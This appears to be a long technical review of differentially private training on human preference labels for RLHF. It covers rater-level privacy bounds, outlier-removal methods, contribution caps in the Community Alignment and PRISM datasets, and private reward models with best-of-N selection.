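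Setting the two terms of the upper bound equal gives a break-even number of raters, d/ε². The experiments trained only the last layer of a small language model. If that layer has d = 768 weights, the break-even number is about 85 at ε = 3 and 12 at ε = 8. But the full theorem multiplies the privacy term by a logarithm of 30 or so, which multiplies the break-even number by the square of that factor, to about 96,000 and 12,000. The lower bound gives a break-even number below one. This range is so wide that the bounds are useful for predicting how the error changes with the number of raters, but not for choosing that number.

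### The minimum pool in the proofs

The proofs also assume a minimum number of raters, but a reward model trained with only that many may still be very inaccurate. According to Lowy and colleagues, an earlier method by Bassily and Sun required at least √d/ε people, where d is the number of parameters. That is 28/ε for 768 weights but 77,000/ε for the 6 billion parameters of InstructGPT's reward model. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *On User-Level Private Convex Optimization*, removed the dependence on d, but their method was too slow for large problems. Asi and Liu reduced the running time to polynomial and needed a number of people that grows only with the logarithm of d.

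Lowy and colleagues then made the computation faster. Ignoring constants, their formulas give about 370,000 gradient computations for 90,000 labels, compared with 27 million for Asi and Liu's method. They have not applied the faster method to preference labels.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem divides the pool into separate groups, which train the model one after another. Each group must have more than

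ln(mdn_i) · ln(mdn_i/δ) / ε

raters, where n_i is the size of the group. With fifty labels per rater, 768 weights and δ = 0.00001, there are three groups, and the smallest has an eighth of the raters. Taken at face value, the condition requires a total of about 3,800 raters at ε = 1, 1,100 at ε = 3 and 380 at ε = 8. A pool of 1,800 is therefore large enough for the two values of ε in the experiments.

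However, the experiments did not follow the theorem's procedure. They used one group instead of three and made five passes through the raters in batches of 50, or about 180 rounds. To guarantee accuracy, the theorem's procedure runs for on the order of m²n_i² rounds, or about two billion for the largest group, and every rater in the group takes part in every round.

The small batches also cause a problem for privacy. Asi and Liu's proof that the outlier test is private requires at least

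40 · ln(4T/δ) / ε

raters in the test. For 180 rounds this is about 240 raters at ε = 3 and 90 at ε = 8, but Zhang and colleagues tested only the 50 in each batch. Asi and Liu's main theorem states a smaller constant, under which a batch of 50 would be large enough at ε = 8 but not at ε = 3. By either condition, the published proof does not establish the guarantee reported for ε = 3.

With a batch of only 50, noise in the test can also stop training by accident. At ε = 3, the calculated chance that the noisy count falls below the threshold at least once in 180 rounds is about five in six, even if all raters' gradients are identical. At ε = 8, it is below 1%. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether any of their runs stopped early.

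### Film reviews and Reddit summaries

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF, user-wise DP-SGD, group privacy and randomised response at ε = 3 and ε = 8, with δ = 0.00001. They trained a reward model with each method, then used that reward model to tune the language models Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-2-7B with PPO.

The first task, with 2,500 raters and ten labels each, was to continue film reviews from the IMDb dataset in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier scored the results, and Zhang and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far from the original. AUP-RLHF scored highest for both language models and both values of ε. Dividing ε among ten labels is less damaging than dividing it among fifty. By the formula above, randomised response leaves the equivalent of 3,600 of the 25,000 labels at ε = 8 and 550 at ε = 3.

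The second task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with 1,800 raters and fifty labels each. GPT-4 compared each tuned model's summaries with those of the same model before preference training, so a win rate below 50% means the tuning made the summaries worse. At ε = 3, all four methods were below 50% for both language models. AUP-RLHF had the best win rates overall, and on Gemma-2-2B its rate rose from 39% at ε = 3 to 63% at ε = 8. The paper does not state how many summaries GPT-4 compared. If it compared a hundred, chance alone could move a win rate by about ten points.

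For 768 weights and 180 rounds, the yardstick from the InstructGPT case gives a requirement of about 450 raters at ε = 8 and 1,030 at ε = 3, or 670 and 1,550 after allowing for typical disagreement between raters. The experiment had 1,800 raters and still failed at ε = 3, which supports treating the yardstick as a minimum.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how much noise two of the methods need when the same labels come from fewer people. The total stays at 90,000 labels, which determines the second column below.

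| Labels per rater | Raters | AUP-RLHF, ε = 1 | AUP-RLHF, ε = 3 | AUP-RLHF, ε = 8 | User-wise, ε = 1 | User-wise, ε = 3 | User-wise, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18,000 | 0.366 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 1.101 | 0.726 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 0.586 | 0.175 | 0.102 | 1.284 | 0.809 | 0.578 |
| 20 | 4,500 | 1.051 | 0.246 | 0.128 | 1.631 | 0.928 | 0.639 |
| 50 | 1,800 | 2.429 | 0.461 | 0.189 | 2.402 | 1.182 | 0.750 |

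Collecting the labels from 18,000 people instead of 1,800 would cut AUP-RLHF's noise at ε = 3 by 70%. AUP-RLHF needs less noise than user-wise DP-SGD in every case except fifty labels per rater at ε = 1, where it needs slightly more.

In theory, AUP-RLHF's advantage should grow with the number of labels per rater, but in the table it shrinks at every value of ε. One likely reason is that the experiments averaged only ten labels per rater in each round, however many the rater had. Those averages vary as much for a rater with fifty labels as for a rater with ten.

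Newer methods for private preference data, such as those of Jiang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues, mostly still protect less than a rater's full set of labels. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026), which covers rankings of several answers, defines its privacy guarantee per item.

### Raters on paper

Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they assigned labels to raters. It is unlikely that 1,800 real people each produced exactly fifty labels. In the film task, 2,500 raters with ten labels each make 25,000 labels, which is also the number of reviews in IMDb's standard training set. This suggests that each "rater" was just a block of reviews.

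If the blocks were random, they were an easy case for outlier removal. Random blocks from one dataset differ only by chance, whereas real raters also differ in taste, strictness and care. The experiments would then show how the method handles the number of raters, but not how it handles their disagreements.

The experiments also used no encryption. The outlier test measures the distance between every pair of raters' gradients in a batch (1,225 distances for 50 raters), so the server has to see each gradient. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the gradients, which isn't enough to calculate those distances. The raters' devices could run the test under a more general form of encrypted computation, but that would be much more work than adding masks.

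User-wise DP-SGD needs only the sum of the raters' clipped gradients, so it fits secure aggregation far better. A developer who wants encryption may therefore have to accept its higher noise. As in the experiments by Kairouz and colleagues, the identities of the raters in each batch would still be visible to the server, which weakens the privacy guarantee against it.

### How close real gradients are

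Chua and colleagues, who included Daogao Liu, tested Asi and Liu's method on the emails and book summaries. For most settings, the method needed less noise than user-wise DP-SGD only if τ was below a tenth of the clipping limit C. In the real data, τ had to be about as large as C for the gradients to pass the method's test. With a τ small enough to reduce the noise, they would almost certainly have failed, and training would have stopped. Zhang and colleagues cite the study but do not discuss this result.

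The threshold is so low because the outlier test uses half of the privacy budget and the algorithm multiplies τ by √(8 · ln(e^ε · T/δ)) before it adds noise. For 180 rounds at ε = 3, this factor is about 13.

Fifty labels are probably too few to meet the threshold. Each rater's average gradient has a part that all raters share and a random part that depends on which comparisons the rater saw. Suppose C is about equal to the length of the shared part. If the random part of a single label's gradient is also that long, two raters' averages typically come within a tenth of C of each other only after about 200 labels each. If it is three times as long, they need about 1,800 labels each.

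AUP-RLHF's noise in the summary task was therefore surprisingly low, at 39% of user-wise DP-SGD's noise when ε = 3. If both noise figures follow the published algorithms, τ was at most about 3% of C. Either the raters' gradients were remarkably similar, or the clipping limit C was much larger than it needed to be. In the second case, lowering C would have reduced the noise of user-wise DP-SGD and narrowed the gap between the methods. The published settings include neither τ nor C, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many raters the test dropped.

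### Raters with minority views

Outlier removal could exclude raters whose values differ from the majority's. Suppose a batch of 50 contains two camps, with gradients less than τ apart within a camp and more than 2τ apart between camps. With five raters in the smaller camp, the average count in step 2 is (45² + 5²)/50 = 41, just above the threshold of 40. Training continues, but step 3 drops all five because each has only five gradients in range. With six raters in the smaller camp, the average count falls to 39.4 and, ignoring the noise, training stops.

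The limit is about 11% for batches of any size. A smaller minority has no influence on that round's update, and a larger one prevents the developer from training a model. The algorithm would also drop a rater who maliciously reversed every label, which is useful, but it cannot distinguish that rater from a sincere dissenter.

Asi and Liu prove that if all the gradients are within τ of a common point, the method very probably drops nobody. Lowy and colleagues make the same point about data in which everyone's records come from one distribution. These results answer the objection only for pools without a minority, because the labels of raters with different values come from different distributions. Chua and colleagues call the assumption too restrictive for real data.

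A developer can keep the minority by choosing a τ larger than the distance between the groups, but this requires more noise. User-wise DP-SGD never drops any raters, and a dissenter's gradient counts as much as any other of the same length. That is a good reason to prefer it when raters are known to disagree about values, even if it needs more noise.

A reward model may not reflect a minority's views even if every rater is kept in the average, because the majority can still outvote the minority. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) makes this objection to all methods that train one shared reward model, arguing that they impose a consensus that does not exist. *APPA* (2026) instead has each group of people score the answers separately. The server combines the groups' scores with weights that it adjusts during training,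 and it never has direct access to a group's preference data.

A developer could also train several small private reward models. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses linear reward models that can vary between clusters of preferences, and reports that a linear model performed competitively with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 reward model. But its guarantee covers single records, and rater-level privacy would add proportionally more noise in small clusters. An 11% minority of 1,800 raters is about 200 people. By the yardstick, a linear model with 768 weights trained on their labels in a single round would have noise with a length of about 8% of the clipping limit at ε = 8 and 52% at ε = 1. With 100 rounds, these figures would be ten times as high. The developer would also have to sort raters into clusters without revealing who belongs to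 which, which would use up part of each rater's ε.

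## The 3,603 annotators of the Community Alignment dataset

Meta's Community Alignment dataset has 3,603 raters, slightly more than the 3,400 needed, by the yardstick from the InstructGPT case, for a linear reward model with 2,048 weights, 100 rounds of training and ε = 1. The data are public, but no differentially private training run on them is known, so the effects of privacy given below are all calculated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the raters in enough detail to make these calculations possible. Zhang, Lei and colleagues assume in their rater-level theory that everyone supplies the same number of labels, but Meta's raters did very unequal amounts of work.

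### How Meta collected the labels

The raters live in India (1,192), Brazil (703), the United States (672), Italy (531) and France (505). A labelling company recruited them in two waves in 2025 and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. Each conversation lasted two to four turns, and at every turn the rater chose the best of four answers. Each choice counts as one comparison but ranks the chosen answer above three others, so the dataset's 233,319 comparisons contain about 700,000 pairwise preference labels. Raters made about 65 comparisons each on average. The median was 67 comparisons in 26 conversations, and the busiest rater completed 249 conversations.

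Some conversations opened with a prompt from a shared list of 1,146, which translators put into the other languages. Raters wrote the other opening prompts and every later prompt themselves. At least ten raters judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, a figure that presumably counts translations separately, since it exceeds 1,146.

Meta also changed how it generated the answers. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore asked a single model to write several answers at once that reflected diverse values. In a test, they used DPO to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards traditional values. The tuned model beat the original 81% of the time when trained on diverse answers, compared with 49% when trained on ordinary answers from one model and 56% on ordinary answers from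 21 models. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the test shows how much the choice of answers matters, but not how well the method works with human labels.

Better answers can thus strengthen the signal without any more raters. But answers that reflect opposing values also divide the raters.

### Ten votes on a prompt

When ten raters choose among four answers, the noise added for privacy often changes which answer wins. At ε = 1, each answer's count needs noise with a standard deviation of 3.73 votes. If seven raters choose the same answer and the other three answers get one vote each, the most popular answer loses 27% of the time. With a split of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it loses 60% of the time.

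Those figures assume that each rater votes on only one shared prompt. The 2,582 shared prompts received at least 25,820 votes, or about seven per rater. Protecting a rater's seven votes together requires √7 times as much noise, or about 10 votes per count. That is as large as the total vote on a prompt with ten voters, where the answer with seven votes would then win only 42% of the time.

Suppose instead that all 3,603 raters had compared the same 65 pairs of answers. The break-even number would be 56 × 65, or about 3,600 raters, which is almost exactly the whole pool. Each result would be as accurate as an exact count of about 1,800 votes. (With four equally popular answers, sampling error is smaller, so the break-even number rises to about 4,800.)

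The number of questions the pool can cover does not depend on how many each rater answers. If the raters divide the questions evenly, halving the number per rater halves the votes on each question, but it also halves the variance of the noise. At ε = 1, the pool breaks even on about 65 questions, and covering all 2,582 shared prompts would take about 144,000 raters. At ε = 8, it would take about 3,700, so the existing pool would be nearly large enough, but the privacy guarantee would be very weak.

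The survey of 15,000 people suits private voting much better. It had 3,000 respondents in each country, and each answered 20 of 60 questions, so a question received about 1,000 votes per country. Protecting all of a respondent's answers at ε = 1 would add noise of about 17 votes to each count. That is 1.7 percentage points, close to the sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the results for each country would still be usable. The survey covers only 60 prompts, though, so it cannot replace a reward model.

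### Pooling gradients from different prompts

At least half of the comparisons in Community Alignment come from later turns, which no two raters share. A reward model can therefore be trained on these comparisons by pooling gradients, but not by aggregating votes.

With all 3,603 raters together, the ratio of the noise's length to the clipping limit would be 0.47 for 2,048 weights, 100 rounds and ε = 1, just within the target of one half. At ε = 8, it would be 0.08. For an adapter with a million weights, the ratio would be 10 at ε = 1 and 1.7 at ε = 8, so the noise would be longer than the strongest possible signal even under the weaker privacy guarantee.

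More disagreement among raters raises the number required. If raters agreed as often as the InstructGPT contractors did, the linear model would need about 5,000 of them at ε = 1. It may need more for Community Alignment, because the dataset's answers were designed to appeal to different values and Meta told raters to follow their own opinions instead of a common rubric.

The annotators wrote their own prompts, and Meta asked them to talk to the model about something important to them, such as religion, family or politics. Methods that protect only the labels, including randomised response, would leave that text unprotected. Clipping each rater's whole gradient and adding Gaussian noise gives a privacy guarantee for both the text and the labels against anyone who later studies the reward model. This does not hide the prompts from the server that generated the answers, because that server had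 to read them.

### Limiting each rater's contribution

The scheme for the forty contractors averages all of a rater's gradients before clipping. Group privacy clips each record separately, so the noise must be large enough to hide the greatest number of records any one rater contributed. A **contribution bound**, or cap, limits that number. *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) describes capping as a well-known technique that, with suitably scaled noise, is often enough to protect unusually active users.

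If the server clips each conversation's gradient to length c and accepts at most k conversations per rater, one rater can move the sum by up to kc. The noise must grow in proportion to k. The signal grows more slowly, because many raters have fewer than k conversations to give. For a given cap, the pool has the same ratio of noise to clipping limit as

(conversations kept) / k

raters who each supply the full k conversations. With no cap, k is 249, and a rater with the median of 26 conversations counts for only about a tenth of a full rater.

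Meta published the median and the maximum but not each rater's total, so the table below gives ranges. The median rater made about 2.6 comparisons per conversation, which suggests about 90,000 conversations in total. Half the raters completed at least 26 conversations, and at least 1,850 completed ten or more. The table's last two columns give the ratio of noise to clipping limit for 2,048 weights and 100 rounds.

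| Cap | Conversations kept | Equivalent full raters | Ratio at ε = 1 | Ratio at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 to 36,000 | 2,000 to 3,600 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| 26 | 49,000 to 90,000 | 1,900 to 3,500 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| 100 | 63,000 to 90,000 | 630 to 900 | 1.9 to 2.7 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| None | 90,000 | 360 | 4.7 | 0.75 |

Without a cap on conversations per rater, the busiest rater makes the pool about ten times less useful. A cap of 26 recovers most of that loss. A cap of 10 discards at least 60% of the conversations and reduces the noise only slightly more than a cap of 26, if at all.

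Raising the cap never lowers this ratio. If noise were the only concern, the best cap would be one conversation per rater, which would keep 3,603 full raters but only 4% of the data. The argument for a higher cap is that a model learns more from varied examples. Chua and colleagues measured this trade-off on the Enron emails, where the median sender had two emails and the busiest had 5,049. The table gives the perplexity (lower is better) for different caps on emails per sender.

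| ε | 2 emails | 5 emails | 10 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.67 | 34.26 | 35.23 |
| 3 | 32.01 | 30.92 | 31.45 |
| 8 | 30.13 | 28.74 | 28.51 |
| No noise | 23.00 | 19.88 | 19.53 |

Keeping five emails per sender gave the best result at ε = 1 and 3, and keeping ten did at ε = 8. Choosing each sender's longest emails lowered perplexity by about 0.1 to 0.3 compared with choosing at random. On the book summaries, no selection method was consistently better.

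Averaging before clipping avoids the problem. Every Community Alignment rater then counts as one full rater, however many conversations they completed, and the ratio is 0.47 at ε = 1 with nothing discarded. As with the forty contractors, all raters have equal influence. This is arguably fairer for a model meant to reflect a population, though it gives more weight to raters who did little work.

### Setting and enforcing the cap

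The busiest raters lose the most labels under a cap. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) warns that a strict cap introduces bias by cutting off the tail of the data, where the most interesting cases may lie. The harm to individual raters may be small. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found no significant positive link between how many labels a person had supplied and how well models predicted that person's opinions of a text. This finding is correlational, so it does not prove that discarding labels is harmless.

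Choosing the cap by looking at the data also reveals something about the raters, since the published maximum of 249, for example, describes exactly one person. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), a paper on advertising data, sets the cap at a noisy quantile of contributions per person, which uses a little of the privacy budget. For counts such as votes, *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives a method for choosing a cap that is within a factor of two of the best one when the list of options is fixed.

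To enforce a cap centrally, the server also has to keep a record of who contributed what, when it could otherwise delete those identifiers. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* describes this as a tension between differential privacy and collecting as little data as possible. With secure aggregation, each rater's device can apply the cap itself. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, users can each pick their own examples without affecting anyone else's selection. The devices would still need range proofs to guard against cheating, and someone would have to stop one person from enrolling twice.

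This works because each label belongs to one rater. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) studies records with several owners, where keeping one record counts toward every owner's contribution limit. Preference records would also have more than one owner if one person wrote a conversation and another judged it.

### Splitting the pool by country or outlook

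Developers collect data like these to learn how groups differ. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a single shared reward model misrepresents a minority more than the majority. In a vote, for example, if Americans are 19% of the pool and their support for an answer is ten percentage points higher than everyone else's, the pooled result understates Americans' support by about eight points and overstates everyone else's by about two.

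Training a separate model for each country would fix this. It would not use extra ε, because each rater belongs to only one country. But each model would need the full amount of noise, with only a fraction of the raters to outweigh it. The table applies the yardstick to several groups, with 2,048 weights and each rater's gradients averaged before clipping.

| Group | Raters | 1 round, ε = 1 | 100 rounds, ε = 1 | 100 rounds, ε = 8 |
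|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 3,603 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| India | 1,192 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.23 |
| Brazil | 703 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| United States | 672 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Italy | 531 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.51 |
| France | 505 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 0.54 |
| Very left-leaning, all countries | about 284 | 0.59 | 5.9 | 0.96 |
| Very right-leaning, all countries | about 210 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 1.3 |

At ε = 1, no country has enough raters to train its own model for 100 rounds. Five separate models would need about 3,400 raters each, or 17,000 in total. A developer could instead train one shared model and let only a few weights vary by country. France's 505 raters could support about 45 such weights over 100 rounds, or fewer if the same ε must also cover training the shared model.

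Whether a split is worthwhile depends on how much the groups really differ. Suppose the developer wants to know what Americans prefer on the 65 two-way questions. Without privacy, a separate American count is more accurate than the pooled result once Americans differ from the other raters by about two points. At ε = 1, the difference has to be about six points, because the noise adds an error of 4.5 points to the American count but less than one point to the pooled one.

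Differences between countries may well be too small to justify splitting the raters by country. In the survey of 15,000, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found great variety within each country but little difference between countries on the two value scales they studied. They used everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and political questions might divide countries more. If the result holds, splitting by country adds all the noise of a split and gains little. Splitting by values or political outlook might reveal more, but those groups are smaller. Only about 2% of the Italian raters, nine people, called themselves very right-leaning.

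Political outlook is also private. To hide each rater's group from the server, each device could send a block of numbers for every group and fill in only the block for its rater's group. The masks would hide which block was filled in. The noise in each block would stay the same, because each rater still changes only one block. With five countries and seven answers to the question about outlook, each device would send 35 blocks. For a linear model with 2,048 weights, that is about 140 kilobytes per round at 16 bits per number.

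Privacy noise can also obscure the results of simple subgroup analyses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looks for sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users too readily, in the choices of the American raters. The study has 267 pairs of answers in one category, contested claims about how users see themselves. The chosen answer was less agreeable in 34.5% of the pairs and more agreeable in 20.2%, a gap of 14 points. Each choice produces three pairs, so a rater who made four choices in that category could shift the difference by 12 pairs. Hiding that rater's choices at ε = 1 requires noise of about 45 pairs, or 17 points, which is more than the gap. Limiting each rater to one choice would cut the noise to 11 pairs but might also discard many of the 89 choices.

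### The cost of a balanced sample

Even a developer who wants only one model may not want to use the whole pool, because its demographics are skewed. In India, for example, 69% of the raters are men. Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore selected a subset of 2,215 people whose mix of age, gender and ethnicity is close to their targets for each country. Using only this subset raises the ratio for the linear model from 0.47 to 0.76 at ε = 1.

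The scarcest group limits the size of a balanced subset. France had about 39 raters aged 55 or over, 8% of its total. They make up 17% of the French subset of 225 people, so the subset appears to include all of them. A developer could instead keep all 505 French raters and give the older ones 2.25 times the average weight. But the noise has to be large enough to hide the contribution of the most heavily weighted rater, so it would grow by the same factor, and the result would be as noisy as one from a pool of 225. Weighting would keep more data, but reducing the noise would require recruiting more older people.

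Recruiting the annotators was difficult. Raters over 55 often struggled with the labelling software and needed help by video call. A scheme that also required them to keep a device online for encrypted training would probably lose more of them.

### PRISM's 1,500 participants

PRISM, the dataset that supplied the question about South Africa's president, has fewer raters, but the work was divided more evenly among them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and asked each to hold six conversations with language models. The participants completed 8,011 conversations on subjects they chose.

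PRISM's limit of six conversations per rater bounds each rater's contribution while discarding almost no data. If a developer clips each conversation separately, PRISM is equivalent to about 1,300 full raters, while Community Alignment without a cap is equivalent to only 360, although it has nearly nine times as many comparisons. With a cap of 26, or with averaging, Community Alignment is ahead again. With averaging, PRISM's ratio for the linear model over 100 rounds is 1.1 at ε = 1 and 0.18 at ε = 8.

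PRISM is even less suited to votes on individual answers, because participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues did find some clusters of equivalent questions, including one in which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Noise of 3.73 votes would be more than half the size of either group.

Votes on whole models are more practical, since the same 21 models appear throughout the dataset. Small samples cause problems even without differential privacy. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models were almost tied. They also let random samples of 10 to 100 people choose one model for everyone, and the smaller samples more often chose one that the wider population liked less. All-male samples tended to choose models that suited other people less well.

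Privacy noise would make estimates from small samples much less accurate. The average participant rated 14 of the 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. If each participant contributes an average score for up to 14 models, protecting all of those scores at ε = 1 adds an error of about 10 points to each model's average in a sample of 100 people, and about 0.7 points with all 1,500 participants.

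## A private reward model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data

By the yardstick from the InstructGPT case, the number of raters needed grows with the square root of the number of trained weights, so a reward model with a hundredth of the weights needs a tenth of the raters. The table applies this yardstick, assuming rater-level privacy, to three model sizes that researchers have used with the roughly 161,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF.

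| Trained weights | Raters needed, 1 round, ε = 1 | Raters needed, 100 rounds, ε = 1 | Raters needed, 100 rounds, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 | 330 | 54 |
| 2,049 | 340 | 3,400 | 540 |
| 102,400 | 2,400 | 24,000 | 3,800 |

The experiments protected single comparisons or labels rather than raters. They show how much a small model can learn despite the noise, but not how many raters it needs.

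### Spending privacy only on the reward

In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun add noise only when training the reward model. A fixed language model turns each prompt and answer into numerical features, and they train a linear reward model on those features with DP-SGD. The language model that writes the answers never trains on the private comparisons. The reward model only affects which of those answers the user gets.

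Ideally, the system would give answer a to prompt x with probability proportional to

π₀(a | x) · e^(η · r(x, a)),

where π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the private score and η (eta) sets how strongly the scores count. Suppose the original model has two equally likely answers and one scores a point higher. The system then gives the better answer 62% of the time at η = 0.5, 73% at η = 1 and 88% at η = 2. Exact probabilities require a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible for long texts. For language models, Cho and Sun therefore use best-of-N: the original model writes N answers, and the system returns the one with the highest private score.

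The ranking causes no further privacy loss because of **post-processing**, the rule that later computation on a private result cannot weaken its guarantee. The rule holds because any set of final outcomes corresponds to a set of reward models that lead to it, and the definition of differential privacy already limits how much one record can change the probability of that set. A developer can rank a million answers, or use other public models to write them, under the original guarantee. The rule no longer applies if the developer uses the private comparisons again, for example to pick the most accurate of several reward models.

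Best-of-N requires generating N times as much text, and it can only return an answer that the original model produced. In one test, a user asked for a chief executive's phone number. The system returned an invented number when it chose from two or four candidates, and a refusal when it chose from eight or more.

### Why noise in the language model does more harm

In a linear reward model, the gradient from one comparison is never longer than the difference between the two feature vectors. If no feature vector is longer than L, a clipping limit of 2L leaves every gradient unchanged. DPO, which trains the language model directly, has no such bound on its gradients. Its gradient includes the change in an answer's probability divided by that probability, which can be very large for an unlikely answer. Clipping then distorts the average gradient, and the privacy noise adds further error.

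A language model also tends to have more trained weights than a reward model. Cho and Sun trained 102,400 weights for their private DPO baseline and 2,049 for the reward model. With the same clipping limit and noise multiplier, the noise vector for the DPO baseline is about seven times as long.

Noise in a reward model can lead the system to choose a worse answer from those the original model wrote, while noise in a language model's weights can degrade everything the model writes. A developer who adds noise to both models must divide either the comparisons or the privacy budget between the two stages.

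### How many comparisons the bounds require

Cho and Sun measure how far the system falls short of the best possible one, in expected true score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. For n comparisons and d features, without constants and logarithms, they prove that the shortfall is at most

ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²).

The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second is the cost of privacy. They also prove that, for ε up to 1 and a fixed η, no private method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of

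max{ d/n, min[ 1/(nε), d/(n²ε²) ] }.

The two terms of the upper bound are equal at n = 1/ε² comparisons. Above that, sampling error dominates and the upper and lower bounds agree. Between d/ε and 1/ε², the privacy term dominates and the bounds still agree. This range exists only if d is smaller than 1/ε, so with d = 2,048 features, ε would have to be below 0.0005. When n is below both d/ε and 1/ε², the bounds can differ, and Cho and Sun do not claim that their method is optimal.

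Taken literally, 1/ε² means that privacy stops mattering after one comparison at ε = 1, or 100 comparisons at ε = 0.1. The formula gives such low numbers because it omits large factors. According to the appendix, the error from privacy noise also contains

log²(n/δ) · log(1/δ),

which is about 5,500 for 32,000 comparisons and δ = 0.00001. Another omitted factor is L²/λ, where λ is the same quantity as κ in Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds. Cho and Sun treat this ratio as a constant, but it is at least d/4 for any set of features. If the sampling term stays as stated, the crossover is therefore at least of order d/ε², even before the logarithms.

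The same ratio appears in the theorem's minimum sample size,

n ≥ 32 · (L²/λ) · ln(d/ρ),

where ρ is the permitted chance of failure. With 2,048 features and ρ = 5%, this means at least 174,000 comparisons, more than HH-RLHF contains. The theorem therefore does not cover the experiment on HH-RLHF.

### Simulations with seven features

Cho and Sun first tested the method on artificial comparisons, with 30 runs per setting. The table shows how often each method produced a system worse than the original at ε = 1 with seven features. The method in the last column splits the data between a private reward model and a private policy.

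| η | Comparisons | Private reward only | Private DPO | Private reward and policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 20% | 100% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| 1 | 100 | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| 1 | 500 | 13% | 17% | 47% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| 2 | 100 | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| 2 | 500 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

If each comparison came from a different person, the private reward would usually do harm with 100 raters and usually help with 500. The yardstick's figure of about 200 raters, for seven weights and 100 rounds, is between the two.

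The private reward has a clear advantage over private DPO only at η = 0.5, where its average shortfall with 1,000 comparisons was 0.024, compared with 0.270 for private DPO. At η = 1, both shortfalls were about 0.043. At η = 2 with only 100 comparisons, the private reward had a larger shortfall than private DPO (0.323 compared with 0.176) because a high η also amplifies errors in the scores.

Even the result at η = 0.5 may partly reflect tuning. For a policy built on the same seven features, DPO and reward learning are the same regression in different units, and a suitable step size and clipping limit would make them equivalent. Cho and Sun found that larger clipping limits made private DPO worse, but do not report adjusting the step size to match.

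The simulations also give a more realistic estimate than 1/ε² of the number of comparisons at which privacy error equals sampling error. With 1,000 comparisons and η = 1, doubling ε from 1 to 2 reduced the private reward's shortfall from 0.043 to 0.020. If the privacy error shrinks with 1/ε², as in the formula, it makes up about 0.031 of the 0.043 and would equal the sampling error at roughly 2,500 comparisons. This estimate rests on only two averages, but it suggests that privacy error can remain the larger of the two well beyond the single comparison that 1/ε² gives at ε = 1.

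### The Gemma experiment

For the test on real data, Cho and Sun took 40,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, using 32,000 for training and 8,000 for testing. They used 2,048 features from Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google language model, and gave the reward model one weight per feature plus a constant. They trained it for two passes through the data with δ = 0.00001. The table shows how often each method scored the human-preferred answer higher, averaged over three runs.

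| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward and policy | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the private reward model clearly learned something. Quadrupling ε improved its accuracy by less than a percentage point, which suggests that privacy noise was not the main limit. The yardstick supports this, since it puts the noise over 100 rounds at ε = 1 at only about 5% of the clipping limit if each comparison counts as one rater. Cho and Sun suggest that the fixed features limited accuracy, but they did not train the same reward model without noise, so we don't know how much privacy reduced its accuracy.

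The comparison with the baselines is less informative than it looks because Cho and Sun scored the methods differently. They scored the private reward model by its own output and the other two methods by the total probability that the language model gave each answer, which tends to be lower for longer answers regardless of quality. DPO's own measure avoids much of this problem by comparing the trained model's probability with the original model's. Without a score for the untrained Gemma model, it's unclear whether private DPO learned almost nothing or the test failed to detect what it learned.

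The privacy unit is one complete record: the prompt, both answers and the label. Cho and Sun chose it to protect users whose prompts may contain medical or financial details.

### Synthetic comparisons from 20 directions

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* uses a much smaller reward model and puts it to a different use. Gao and Yang's method, DPPrefSyn, produces artificial comparisons that a developer can use to train any language model:

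1. A public model converts each prompt and answer into 1,024 numbers. The method subtracts the numbers for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one.
2. A private form of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduces the differences to 20 numbers.
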